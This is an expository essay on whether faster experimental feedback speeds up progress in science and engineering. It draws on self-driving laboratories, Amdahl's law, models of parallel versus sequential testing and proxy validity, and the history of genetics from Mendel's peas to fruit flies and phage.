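# The Speed of Experimental Feedback and Progress in Science and Engineering

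## What counts as fast feedback in research

Experimental feedback is the information a test gives the person who ran it, such as whether a model wing stalled or a compound killed the bacteria. Researchers in many fields believe that the speed of this feedback largely determines how fast a field advances. In *How Business Experimentation Fuels Innovation*, the management scholar Stefan Thomke credits Thomas Edison with saying, in effect, that success depends on how many experiments a person can fit into a day.

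Edison's measure counts experiments per day. It leaves out the cost of each experiment, the wait for any single result, and how well the result predicts the outcome the researcher cares about. People use "fast" to mean several of these things, so it helps to separate them in a real case before asking whether faster feedback leads to faster progress.

### One cycle, with the clock running

An experimental cycle is one round of choosing a test, preparing it, running it, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The steps are easiest to see in a "self-driving laboratory", where software and robots carry out all of them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle in such a laboratory. The software keeps a model of what is known so far, selects the next experiment and turns that choice into instructions for the machines. The machines run the experiment, then the software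 analyses the data, updates its model and starts again.

*Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes SAMPLE, a self-driving laboratory used to search for a more heat-tolerant enzyme. SAMPLE could join 34 ready-made DNA fragments into 1,352 different enzyme sequences. In each round it picked three to test, based on their heat tolerance as predicted by a statistical model, the uncertainty of that prediction, and the probability that the enzyme would work at all. Robots then assembled the gene (about 1 hour), made many copies of it (1 hour), produced the protein in a cell extract (3 hours), and heated samples to find the temperature at which half the enzyme permanently stops working within ten minutes (3 hours). The whole process, from requested design to data point, took 9 hours.

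At that rate, and without breaks, the system could complete 20 rounds in one to two weeks, but they took just under six months. A shipping delay stopped work for two and a half months, and downtime, robot faults and restocking took up much of the rest. The commercial laboratory that hosted the experiments needed about 10 hours per round, so testing took roughly 200 of some 4,300 hours, or under 5%. Halving the duration of every chemical step would have saved about four days. Rapp and colleagues think better planning could shorten the whole campaign to two months, and they estimate that human researchers would need six to twelve months for similar work.

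The number of cycles depended partly on luck. Four copies of the software started from the same six natural enzymes, but small differences in their measurements of those enzymes led the copies to search in different directions. One found heat-tolerant sequences by round 7, while another needed 17 rounds. About 9% of the experiments failed outright.

When people do the work, the delay often comes from thinking. In *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, Meyer recalls a laboratory where the run itself, a bath, took an hour, while design and analysis took two days. Meyer thinks current AI tools would cut those two days to the length of a coffee break, but says nearly all the learning came from working out during that time why the last run had behaved as it did. A laboratory that removes the time between runs may therefore lose some of the learning too.

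### The terms, and how they come apart

*Turnaround time* is the time from deciding to run a test to having a usable result. For SAMPLE, it was 9 or 10 hours in principle, but in practice it averaged about nine days over those six months.

*Throughput* is the number of tests a laboratory completes in a given period, whether serially (one after another, so that each informs the next) or in parallel (many at once). SAMPLE ran three per round. *Machine learning approaches for electrocatalyst design in water splitting* compares five autonomous chemistry laboratories, with throughputs of about 50 to 200 experiments or samples a day. Larger batches do not always yield more information per test. When Rapp and colleagues simulated their search, smaller batches did slightly better.

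*Cost per test* is what it sounds like. Twenty rounds of three tests cost about $5,200, or some $87 each.

The *target* is the real outcome a researcher cares about, such as a patient's recovery or an aircraft's drag in flight. A *proxy test* is a faster, cheaper or safer test that stands in for it. *Predictive validity* is how closely results on the proxy agree with results on the target, and drug researchers often express it as a correlation. SAMPLE's robotic measurement was also a proxy, and it correctly showed that the enzymes had improved but overstated the gains. By that measurement, each copy of the software had found enzymes at least 12 °C more stable than the natural ones it started from. When people made the best enzymes in living bacteria and measured them by ordinary laboratory methods, all four were still more stable than the best natural enzyme, with the top two nearly 10 °C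 ahead.

Proxies vary in how closely they match a real test. *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (1998), from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, describes computer simulation as often less accurate than a real test but able to produce much more data per run. A rough physical prototype usually costs more than a simulation but behaves more like the finished product.

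A test can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as when a quick test is expensive to run in bulk. Leaving aside the DNA fragments, a SAMPLE test used about $47 of reagents and robot time, so testing all 1,352 sequences would cost more than $60,000 if those costs grew in proportion. Each result would take no more than a day or so of laboratory time, but the budget would limit how many sequences could be tested. In *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* (2025), Stephen Malina writes that putting a gene for a glowing protein into bacteria costs under $100 and takes a few days, while a cycle of drug research in mice is nearly impossible to finish in under two to four weeks for less than a thousand dollars.

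At the other extreme, a test can be slow by a programmer's standards but cover thousands of cases at once. *Genome-scale CRISPR-Cas9 Knockout and Transcriptional Activation Screening* (Joung, Konermann and colleagues, 2017) describes how to use the gene-cutting tool CRISPR to switch off 19,050 human genes, mostly one per cell, within a single large population of cells. The researcher then exposes the cells to a pressure such as a cancer drug and sequences the survivors' DNA to learn which missing genes helped them. The screen takes 9 to 15 weeks, and checking the resulting candidates individually takes another four to five. Checking all 19,050 genes individually, one after another, would take a laboratory well over a thousand years.

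In parallel testing on this scale, the researcher learns nothing until the end, so no result can guide another test in the same batch. The pooled method also works only where the effect shows up in cell growth, cell death or a marker that a sorting machine can read. *CRISPR-Cas9 screen in human embryonic stem cells*, a protocol for a related screen, describes such work as expensive, labour-intensive and slow.

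High-throughput experiments can also give misleading results. Before CRISPR, biologists ran similar screens with short RNA molecules that reduce a gene's activity. These molecules often reduced it only partly and affected other genes as well, and Joung and colleagues describe the resulting signal as weak relative to the noise. CRISPR screens proved more consistent, but they also produce false positives. When cancer cells carry many copies of a stretch of DNA, cutting it can harm the cell regardless of what the targeted gene does.

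"Fast" can also mean either that a laboratory finishes the same tests sooner or that it needs fewer of them. *Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning* (2021) calls these time efficiency and sample efficiency, and reports both for Clio, a robot that tests battery fluids. A graduate student working through a fixed grid over a tenth of the possible recipes would need three times as many samples as Clio did. Clio finished in two working days what would take the student more than a working week. The comparison somewhat overstates Clio's advantage, since a good student would drop parts of the grid after seeing the early results.

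### Spescha's six conditions

In *Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress*, a 2026 preprint from ETH Zurich, Andrin Spescha tries to identify which features of testing determine how fast a whole science progresses. He starts from trial and error. Experimenters learn from a trial when it shows how far the outcome differed from what they expected, which requires a measurement they can trust. Every measurement depends on what philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses, the things that must hold besides the idea under test. For example, the thermometer must read correctly, the sample must be pure, and the statistical model must suit the data.

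Three of his conditions concern the quality of results. Results must be true, meaning unbiased in the statistical sense, which requires the auxiliary hypotheses to be true. They must be certain, meaning that they stay the same when the experimenter changes a minor detail of the set-up. They must also be detailed, because researchers can learn more from a detailed result about what to change next.

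The other three concern quantity. Results must come fast, so that researchers can alter the set-up and try again. They must be cheap, because nobody will pursue a promising experiment that costs too much. Lastly, the experiments must be parallelizable. For Spescha, this includes running many tests at once, but also requires that different scientists can repeat each other's experiments and extend them in useful ways.

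Spescha holds that all six are necessary. If one is too weak, the field moves slowly or not at all, and strength in the others can only partly make up for it. His example of successful compensation is the Salk Institute, a biology laboratory in California that the sociologist Bruno Latour studied in the 1970s. Its tests for active substances in the brain gave unbiased but uncertain results, but they were fast, cheap and numerous, and the biologists checked each candidate by two separate routes before naming it. Spescha says that speed cannot make up for noise beyond some level.

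In discussing the social sciences, Spescha considers the quality of feedback as much as its speed. A statistical analysis may take seconds, but the computer returns a tidy result even if the researcher chose a bad comparison group. Such a test is about as quick and cheap as a test can get, yet it can be thoroughly misleading. By contrast, a machine or program built on a false assumption tends to break, which Spescha thinks is why fields that build technologies advance fastest.

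Spescha roughly ranks fields by how long researchers wait for results. A programmer gets near-instant feedback on a change to an algorithm. Chemists often have results within hours or days. A randomised controlled trial in medicine can take years, and some experiments in particle physics take decades from the first planning to reliable results. These are illustrations, and he gives no data for them. They also count from different starting points. The figure for particle physics includes designing and building the machine, while the one for computing covers little more than running the code. A fairer comparison would still show a gap, but a narrower one.

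The same preprint has a better comparison because it stays within one field. Drawing on the historian Peter Galison, Spescha notes that physicists in the early twentieth century could rebuild their small, cheap apparatus in many ways, and that since the Second World War particle physics experiments have gone from taking months to taking many years. He attributes part of a slowdown in the field to this change. The history is suggestive, but the remaining questions probably got harder over the same decades, and the history alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the slowdown.

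The claim that the six conditions are necessary is the weakest part of the account. Spescha sets no threshold for "too weak", so in hindsight one can nearly always find a condition that a slow field failed. Testing the account would require scoring fields on the conditions before looking at their progress.

### A weak claim and a strong one

People make two different claims about fast feedback. The weaker one is that faster feedback helps when other things are equal. If a field gets results sooner while its questions, budget and the predictive validity of its tests stay the same, it will learn more per year, provided it has more ideas worth testing. Few people would dispute this, but other things are hard to keep equal. A quicker test is usually a different test, run on a simulation, a smaller model or a mouse, and its agreement with the target changes along with its speed.

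The strong claim is that feedback speed is the main reason fields differ in their rate of progress. Malina comes close to it. He notes that when a cell culture fails to grow, a biologist may need several rounds of experiments, each taking days and ruling out just one cause, while a software engineer with a similar problem can start testing possible causes within minutes. Malina attributes "much of the gap in velocity" between the computational and the biological sciences to this difference. But the difference involves both feedback speed and control over the variables, and he doesn't separate the two. Spescha likewise concludes that the nature of testing is the main reason fields like computer science have escaped a general slowdown, but speed is only one of his six conditions.

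Neither of them quite defends the strong claim in its pure form, and it would be hard to do so by comparing whole fields. Sciences of small, well-defined objects tend to have tests that are fast, cheap, accurate and easy to repeat, while economics tends to have tests with none of these features. Comparing computing with economics therefore can't show which feature speeds progress. Better evidence comes from cases in which a single field got faster tests while its subject stayed the same, or in which a field progressed quickly without fast tests.

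Malina wants the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to help make faster experiments in biology a national priority. The weak claim is enough to support this proposal, as long as the faster experiments remain accurate and affordable. A prediction that a field with slow tests will always lag requires the strong claim.

### Measuring progress

Any test of the strong claim needs a measure of progress, and philosophers don't agree on what progress is. Spescha defines it as theories coming closer to the truth. The rival accounts he lists count solved problems, knowledge, understanding or practical usefulness, and one treats progress as ultimately subjective. He replies that these accounts would agree about large differences between fields, such as the rapid advance of computer science. He is probably right about the extremes, but his reply is weaker for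 fields in the middle of the range, or where the measure favours one side from the start. His own example compares new technologies with new economic and social policies, which favours fields that make things.

Counting activity also has problems. *Limitations to scientific progress* (2026), a post on a biologist's blog, NeuroDojo, observes that neuroscience looks extremely healthy by its journals and conference attendance, yet neuroscientists seem to feel that they should be further along. The post responds to an essay by Nanthia Suthana, who puts the field's main limitation down to fragmentation rather than a shortage of data or tools. Researchers work on different species, with different recording methods and traditions of analysis. If she is right, faster experiments would help neuroscience less than the strong claim implies.

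Even robotic chemistry laboratories that do nearly the same work are hard to compare. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures a search method against a reference method using two numbers, one for how much faster it is and one for how much better its results are. In the paper's simulations, the speed advantage depended on the complexity of the space of possible experiments, and the quality advantage depended on that space's statistical properties. Both numbers therefore describe the problem as much as the laboratory. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* (Volk and Abolhasani, 2024) similarly argues that the rate at which a laboratory improves its results need not indicate how well it could do on a different problem. Ranking fields as different as chemistry and sociology therefore calls for a good deal of caution.

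## The argument that faster feedback means faster progress

Ranking whole fields may be close to hopeless, but the usual argument for fast feedback applies within a single field. Shorter experimental cycles let a researcher complete more of them in a year, and so learn more. This can sound too obvious to need defending, but it depends on four premises:

1. Progress comes through trials, and the result of one trial changes what the researcher tries next.
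2. Waiting for results takes up most of the cycle.
3. The test tracks the target, so that a better score on the test means a better real outcome.
4. The gain from each extra trial does not shrink as fast as the trials multiply.

The share of the cycle spent waiting determines how many extra cycles a faster test brings. The rest determine what those cycles are worth.

### Results that guide the next trial

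Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, repeat an example from the economist Herbert Simon. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will, on average, have to test half of the 100 quintillion possibilities, which would take about 1.6 million years at a million tries a second. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all, and could finish by hand within an hour.

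Without the clicks, even great speed doesn't help, because the burglar learns almost nothing from a failed combination about which one to try next. The same is true of researchers whose experiment fails without any hint of the reason. Engineers can sometimes design a product so that tests show which parts work. Loch and colleagues show that when each component serves its own function, designers can test the components separately. Five components with ten options each then need at most 50 tests. If every component affects every function, the designers may have to test all 100,000 combinations.

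The premise also fails when a field advances mainly by other means, such as a theorist finding one explanation for many existing observations. It holds only partly for pooled gene screens, where results can guide only the next screen.

### How much of the cycle is waiting

Suppose a cycle consists of one day of design, nine days of running the experiment and two days of analysis, or 12 days in total. New equipment runs the experiment ten times faster, cutting the nine days to 0.9. The cycle now takes 3.9 days, so it is only 3.1 times faster. Even if the experiment took no time at all, design and analysis would still take three days, so no improvement in the equipment can make the cycle more than four times faster.

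The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this kind of argument about computers with many processors. In a program, some steps have to run one after another however many processors are available, and Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, argued that such steps limit what the extra processors can achieve. Computer scientists now call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share *P* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

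speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *P*) + *P*/*s*).

As *s* grows, the speed-up approaches a limit of 1/(1 − *P*), according to *Moore's Law*, a university teaching page from UMSL. In the 12-day cycle, *P* is 0.75, so the limit is 4.

The first tenfold speedup in experiments saves the researcher 8.1 days per cycle. A second would save only another 0.8 days, and halving the time spent on analysis would save more than that. Any estimate of how far faster experiments could speed up AI research has to account for the same shift in the bottleneck.

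The argument assumes that waiting takes most of the cycle. Loch and colleagues cite Thomas Allen's 1977 finding that the research and development teams he studied spent on average 77.3% of their time on experiments and analysis. If both took no time, the teams would work about 4.4 times faster. But a faster machine shortens only the experiments, and Allen's figure doesn't separate them from analysis. The assumption is false for SAMPLE, where testing took under 5% of the campaign.

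Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher does nothing useful while the experiment runs. In the 12-day cycle, the researcher is busy for only three days, and with enough equipment could rotate among four projects, starting one every three days. That would complete four cycles every 12 days, as many as instant experiments would allow on a single project. But each project would still advance only once every 12 days, so one that needs 30 rounds of learning would take about a year whether or not the other three ran alongside it.

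The law also assumes that the amount of work stays fixed. With faster equipment, a researcher may instead run a bigger or more realistic experiment in the same nine days, which makes each result more valuable but does not shorten the cycle.

### One after another, or all at once

Researchers who can't shorten the wait for a result can often run more tests at once. Suppose one of a machine's 1,024 parts is faulty, and a test takes a day and shows whether a group of parts contains the fault. The tester can check half the parts, then half of whichever group must contain the fault, and so on, finding the fault in ten days with ten tests. Or the tester can check every part separately at the same time, finding it in one day with about a thousand tests.

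This comparison is somewhat unfair to parallel testing. Suppose the parts are numbered from 0 to 1,023, with each number written as ten binary digits. The first test covers every part whose first digit is 1, the second covers every part whose second digit is 1, and so on. The tester can run all ten tests at once, and the results give the binary number of the faulty part. With exactly one fault and a reliable test, the tester gains nothing by seeing one result before choosing the next test. With two faults, this method can identify the wrong part. Faults in parts 1 and 2, for example, give the same results as a fault in part 3, while repeated halving would still find one of the real faults. So learning between tests matters most when the researcher doesn't know in advance what kind of answer to expect.

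Often each test can check only one candidate. Loch and colleagues analyse this case. A designer has a list of candidates, exactly one of which is right, and some idea of how likely each is to be right. Every test costs a fixed amount, and every round adds a further cost for the delay. The designer can test any number of candidates in a round, and stops on finding the right one. They prove that the designer should start with the most likely candidates and work down the list in batches, with each batch less likely to contain the right one than the batch before. The best number of batches grows roughly with the square root of the number of candidates.

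Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, each equally likely to be the right one, and a test costs $1 and each round of waiting costs $200. The cheapest plan is to test them in three batches of about 540, 340 and 140. This costs about $1,040 on average, compared with $1,224 for testing everything at once and about $103,000 for testing one candidate per round. Testing one at a time is cheapest only if a test costs more than about 500 times as much as a round of waiting.

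It makes more sense to run tests in series when they are expensive and in parallel when they are slow. Loch and colleagues point to drug companies, which used to make and test five to ten compounds per round. When the cost per compound fell by orders of magnitude, the companies moved to batches of hundreds or thousands. In the car industry, computer simulation cut the wait for some tests to almost nothing, which favours running small batches in quick succession.

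Faster feedback therefore reduces both the time spent waiting and the number of tests needed. If faster equipment cut the cost of each round of waiting from $200 to $20 in the example above, the best plan would have ten batches. The designer would need about 580 tests on average instead of 720, because more of the planned tests could be skipped once an earlier batch had settled the matter.

Noisy tests complicate this, and Loch and colleagues seem to have changed their minds about how. Their 1999 draft concludes that imperfect tests make parallel testing more attractive, because the designer needs more rounds to be confident and each round adds a delay. The abstract of the published version, *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, concludes that imperfect tests make it less attractive. The published conclusion presumably supersedes the draft's, but a result that can reverse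 like this is a weak basis for advice to laboratories.

In the batches, every candidate is also assumed to offer the same prize at the same cost. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) shows how to search when options differ in cost, delay and possible payoff. It gives each option a "reservation price", the certain payoff that would leave the searcher indifferent between accepting it and paying to investigate the option. The searcher investigates options in descending order of reservation price, and stops when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining option.

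In Weitzman's example, an organisation has two possible ways to make a product more cheaply. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and will save either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one in five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's about 56, and starting with omega is slightly better, worth 56.3 compared with 55.9, though most people would start with alpha. The organisation can skip alpha if omega succeeds and still develop it if omega fails.

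A longer wait always lowers an option's reservation price. If omega took three periods instead of two, its reservation price would drop to about 40, and the organisation should start with alpha. So slow feedback can change which ideas researchers try first, and it counts most heavily against long shots that are slow to test.

Weitzman's rule covers only searches that investigate one option at a time, and it assumes that a result on one option reveals nothing about the others. In a laboratory, learning about other options from each result is often the main reason to run experiments in series. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, also finds that the best order and stopping point can change if the searcher may adopt an option without testing it.

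### What each extra trial adds

Suppose a faster test does bring many more trials. A simple way to estimate their value is to treat each trial as a random draw from a distribution of outcomes and assume the researcher keeps only the best. The table gives the expected best outcome for two distributions. One is the standard normal distribution, or bell curve, with results in standard deviations above the average. The other is a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and a minimum of 1, in which doubling a threshold cuts the share of outcomes above it to a quarter.

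| Trials | Expected best, bell curve | Expected best, Pareto with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 177 |

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a short formula that reproduces the bell-curve column to within 0.01.

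On the bell curve, going from 10 trials to 100 adds 0.97 to the expected best, going to 1,000 adds another 0.73, and going to 10,000 adds 0.61. Each step takes ten times as many extra trials as the last, but the average gain per extra trial falls by a factor of 12 or 13, so the premise fails. The premise holds with the Pareto distribution, where the gain per extra trial falls by a factor of only about 3.2 at each step, and every tenfold increase in trials makes the expected best about 3.2 times larger.

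The economist Charles Jones explains the difference in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). He shows that after *K* draws, the chance that the next one sets a new record is about 1/*K*, whatever the distribution. Records therefore become less frequent at the same pace on the bell curve as in the Pareto case, but the size of the improvement differs. After 1,000 draws from a bell curve, a new record typically beats the old one by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the Pareto case, a new record is on average twice as large as the old one, however large that was. So the value of more trials depends on the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly very good outcomes become rare.

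The benefit of extra trials also varies a good deal among heavy-tailed distributions. Jones shows that with a Pareto exponent β, the best result from *K* trials grows in proportion to *K* to the power 1/β. With an exponent of 4, ten times as many trials make the best result only about 1.8 times larger.

In *Economies of Extremes*, de Treville, Petty and Wager (2014) estimated the value of evaluating more proposals, using 11 years of records from a venture capital firm. The firm received 3,631 proposals, evaluated about 700 and invested in 35. It passed over another 66 that had looked interesting, because nobody had time to evaluate them. De Treville and colleagues based their estimate of tail weight on the returns of companies that had gone public, which correspond to a Pareto exponent of 2.5. With that tail, evaluating the 66 skipped proposals, about 9% more, would have raised the value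 of the chosen investments by about 3.5%. That is some $5 million for a venture portfolio of average size, more than enough to pay for extra staff. With a thin tail, the gain might not have covered the cost. However, companies that go public are unusually successful, so the real tail for proposals may look different.

The shape of the tail also affects how many more tests researchers should run when tests become cheaper. De Treville and colleagues report a result by Dahan and Mendelson on how many product ideas a company should test. If the tail is thin, halving the price of a test justifies running twice as many, and the testing budget stays the same. If the tail is heavy with an exponent of 2, halving the price justifies four times as many tests, so the company should double its budget. The justified increase is smaller when tests serve to catch expensive mistakes early, because the cost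 of a mistake is limited. Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, find that the best number of tests is then the square root of the ratio of the avoidable cost to the cost of one test, so the price has to fall to a quarter to justify twice as many.

Tails are hard to measure because they consist of rare events. Economists have measured them for software companies that run thousands of online experiments, but few fields have comparable records. De Treville and colleagues cite Silverberg and Verspagen's warning that the curve that best fits most of the data often makes the tail look thinner than it is.

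Treating trials as independent random draws from one distribution, as if the researcher had chosen them all in advance, leaves out learning, on which the whole argument depends. A researcher who learns from results will draw from a better distribution in later trials, so the bell-curve column may understate what 10,000 well-chosen trials would achieve. Jones describes another way for progress to continue when the tail is thin. If ideas are combinations of ingredients, each new ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes. With an exponential distribution, which also has a thin tail, each doubling raises the expected quality of the best recipe by the same amount, so steady progress needs only a steady supply of new ingredients. Researchers must then evaluate an exponentially growing number of recipes. Jones recalls the economist George Akerlof's remark that most combinations are like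 chicken ice cream, and argues that researchers can dismiss most bad ones quickly.

### Choosing the best with an imperfect test

All these figures assume that the researcher can tell which trial came out best. With a proxy test, the researcher picks the trial that scored best on the proxy, which may not be the best on the target. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page of statistical methods, shows that when two measures correlate imperfectly, the chance that the winner on one also wins on the other falls towards that of a random pick as the number of candidates grows. The winner on the proxy will still be well above average on the target, but it can fall far short of the best trial.

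Suppose scores on the proxy and the target both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. The chosen candidate's expected score on the target is then half the figure in the table. Testing 1,000 candidates on the proxy and keeping the best yields an average of 1.62 standard deviations above the mean on the target. A researcher with a perfect test would do as well with only 12 candidates, whose best would average 1.63, according to a table of expected rankings from the University of Washington.

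More trials make up for a poor proxy very slowly. To match a perfect test on 100 candidates, a researcher using this proxy would have to test about two million. If the correlation were 0.9 instead, about 250 would be enough. These figures are optimistic, because they assume the correlation holds at the extremes. The more candidates researchers test, the more likely they are to find one that scores well because of a flaw in the test. At that point, running the test faster mostly helps them find such flaws sooner.

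## Fast-breeding organisms in genetics

Geneticists learn how parents pass on a trait by crossing them and counting the offspring that show it, so an experiment takes at least as long as the organism takes to breed. Between the 1850s and the 1940s, leading work on heredity moved from a garden plant to an insect, and then to viruses that multiply in under an hour. The basic question stayed much the same, so genetics comes close to being a single subject whose tests got faster, which comparisons between whole fields can't provide.

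### From one generation a year to one every 40 minutes

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brno, spent two years checking which pea varieties bred true, then crossed peas from 1856 to 1863, according to *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*. He wrote in a letter that one variety had bred true for six generations, and he grew it every year up to 1865, so a pea generation took about a year. In one experiment, 253 hybrid plants gave 7,324 seeds, or about 29 each.

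Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University made the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* famous. The fly can complete its life cycle in ten days and have up to 1,000 offspring (Kohler, 1999, *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*).

The physicist Max Delbrück and his colleagues went further, using bacteria and bacteriophages, or "phages", the viruses that infect bacteria. Luria and Latarjet, in *Ultraviolet Irradiation of Bacteriophage During Intracellular Growth* (1947), grew the gut bacterium *E. coli* in a medium where it divided every 40 minutes. The phage T2 began bursting out of infected cells after 21 minutes and finished within 40, releasing 100 to 150 new phages per cell. Ellis and Delbrück, in *The Growth of Bacteriophage* (1939), had found an average of about 60 per cell for another phage.

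| Organism | Time per generation | Offspring per parent | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pea | about a year | about 29 seeds | 1 |
| Fruit fly | 10 days | up to 1,000 | 36 |
| *E. coli* | 40 minutes | 2 | about 13,000 |
| Phage T2 | 35 to 40 minutes | 100 to 150 | about 13,000 |

The last column overstates how much faster researchers could run experiments. To count phages, an experimenter spreads them on a layer of bacteria and waits several hours or overnight for visible clearings to form, so an experimental cycle takes closer to a day than to 40 minutes. In practice, switching from peas to flies made each cycle about 36 times faster, and switching from flies to phages made it perhaps another ten or twenty times faster.

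### From a white-eyed fly to a map

Kohler disputes the usual textbook account that geneticists picked the fly for its speed. Macmillan's *The Fruit Fly Drosophila melanogaster*, for instance, calls the fly's wide use "no accident" and lists the ten-day generation among its advantages. According to Kohler, flies had been in laboratories for about a decade by 1910, mainly because they suited student projects. They were plentiful in autumn, stayed active through the winter and cost little to replace when a beginner killed a culture. Morgan was using them to test the idea that intense selection would push a species into a period of rapid mutation. He spent about two years on this without success.

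Mutants began to appear between January and May 1910. Kohler attributes this to the size of the experiments. Visible mutations appear in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand, and some of Morgan's experiments required his group to breed and inspect more flies than that. At three per hundred thousand, someone growing 7,000 pea plants a year would wait nearly five years for each new mutant. A hundred fertile pairs of flies could produce enough offspring for three mutants in ten days.

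The most striking mutant was a male with white eyes instead of red. When Morgan crossed it with red-eyed females, the offspring had red eyes. When he crossed those offspring with each other, about a quarter of the next generation had white eyes, all of them male. The one-in-four ratio matched Mendel's, and the link to sex suggested that the gene was on the chromosome that differs between males and females. This result persuaded Morgan, who had been skeptical, that genes have physical locations on chromosomes. The two crosses take about three weeks in flies but would take two years in peas.

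About a dozen more mutants followed within months. Several also showed the link to sex, which mattered because mapping requires several genes on the same chromosome. When an egg forms, the two chromosomes in a pair often swap matching stretches, a process called crossing over. A swap is more likely to separate two genes that lie far apart on a chromosome than two that lie close together.

In 1911 Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, realised that he could measure the distance between genes by how often crossing over separated them. He took 1% of crossing over as one unit of distance. Suppose genes A and B separate in 5% of offspring, and B and C in 10%. If A and C separate in about 15%, B must lie between them. If they separate in about 5%, A lies between the other two. According to the National Academies Press memoir *Alfred Henry Sturtevant*, he went home and spent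 most of the night working out the first chromosome map, neglecting his homework. The map placed six sex-linked mutations along a line.

Sturtevant could finish the work in one night because the data had already been collected. He had counts from tens of thousands of flies, as Caltech's *First Genetic Linkage Map* describes. He needed so many because the distances between genes are small. If two genes are one unit apart, a sample of 100 flies contains on average one fly in which they have separated, and more than a third of such samples contain none. A sample of 10,000 contains about 100, give or take ten, which is enough to place a gene.

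Mapping then led to more mapping, because each large count turned up new mutants, and placing them on the map required more large counts. Kohler compares the fly in this role to a breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes. Morgan wrote to a colleague in early 1911 that he could not have foreseen "such a deluge". The group had previously sorted mutants by body part, such as eyes or bristles, and had to keep rewriting its formulas as new mutants appeared. With mapping, it could simply add new mutants to the map.

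Early fly experiments were fast but unreliable. Wild flies vary widely, and early crosses often failed to match Mendel's ratios. Results also differed depending on where the flies came from and what they ate. Calvin Bridges, another of Morgan's students, spent about a decade assembling stocks with cleaned-up chromosomes that behaved the same way in every laboratory. The group also sent its mutants free to any qualified researcher who asked, so others could repeat and extend the work. In the terms of Spescha's six conditions, the fly was fast from the start, but researchers had to make its results certain and its experiments parallelizable.

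### Platt's rival explanation

The biophysicist John Platt thought that the speed of a field came mostly from somewhere else. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, starts from the observation that some fields, such as molecular biology and high-energy physics, were advancing much faster than others, perhaps by a factor of ten. He considers the usual explanations, which are how tractable the subject is, how good its people are and how much money they get, and finds them "important but inadequate". The primary factor, he argues, is a method that researchers in these fields use systematically and teach to their students. It has four steps:

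1. Devise several rival hypotheses.
2. Devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each rule out at least one of them.
3. Carry it out so as to get a clean result.
4. Split what remains into new hypotheses and start again.

Platt describes this method in use at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where the blackboards listed the latest result at the top, then two or three explanations for it, then the experiments that could tell them apart. He also quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a conference in 1958 that someone who does stupid experiments and finishes one a year can take 50 years to learn how cells make proteins. Szilard said that someone who stops to think will see only about five possible ways and need only a few experiments to distinguish them.

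Szilard's numbers allow a comparison of the two explanations. If each experiment rules out one possibility, a careless researcher with 50 possibilities needs about 50 years at one experiment a year, and a careful researcher with five needs about four. At one experiment a day, the careless researcher needs less than two months and the careful one needs four days. Careful thought cuts the time by a factor of about 12, faster experiments cut it by a factor of 365, and the two gains multiply. This comparison overstates the benefit of speed because it assumes that a careless experiment still rules something out. Many rule out nothing, and repeating those daily brings no progress.

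The history of phages supports Platt on this point. Biologists had studied phages since the 1910s, and phages bred as fast in the 1920s as in the 1940s. But one later phage worker remembered the early literature as a "mud-flat of conflicting reports", according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). Delbrück's three early phage papers stood out to this worker for their logic. Flies, too, spent a decade in laboratories without producing anything important, though they bred as fast then as when the field took off.

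A good example is an experiment that Delbrück and the biologist Salvador Luria published in 1943. When a phage kills a bacterial culture, a few resistant cells usually survive and regrow. Some biologists thought that contact with the phage made a small share of cells resistant. Others thought that the resistance came from chance mutations that had happened earlier. Testing for resistance requires adding the phage, so nobody could directly check whether cells were resistant before contact. Luria measured the proportion of resistant cells, and it seemed to vary from day to day.

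Luria thought of a test while watching a colleague at a slot machine, according to the Genetics Society of America's blog Genes to Genomes. If contact causes resistance, separate cultures should contain similar numbers of resistant cells, apart from ordinary sampling error. If mutations happen at random during growth, the numbers should vary widely, because an early mutant leaves far more descendants than a late one. A mutation five doublings before the end leaves 32 resistant cells, while one 15 doublings before the end leaves about 33,000. He compared many small cultures with repeated samples from a single culture. The separate cultures varied far more, which showed that resistance came from mutation.

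Luria's experiment fits Platt's procedure almost perfectly, because it tested two hypotheses and excluded one of them. More measurements of the old kind would only have added to the confusion. The test also depended on fast growth, since Luria needed a very large number of cells to have any rare mutants to count. A cell that doubles every 40 minutes becomes over 100 million cells in 27 doublings, or 18 hours. Twenty-seven generations would take nine months in flies and 27 years in peas.

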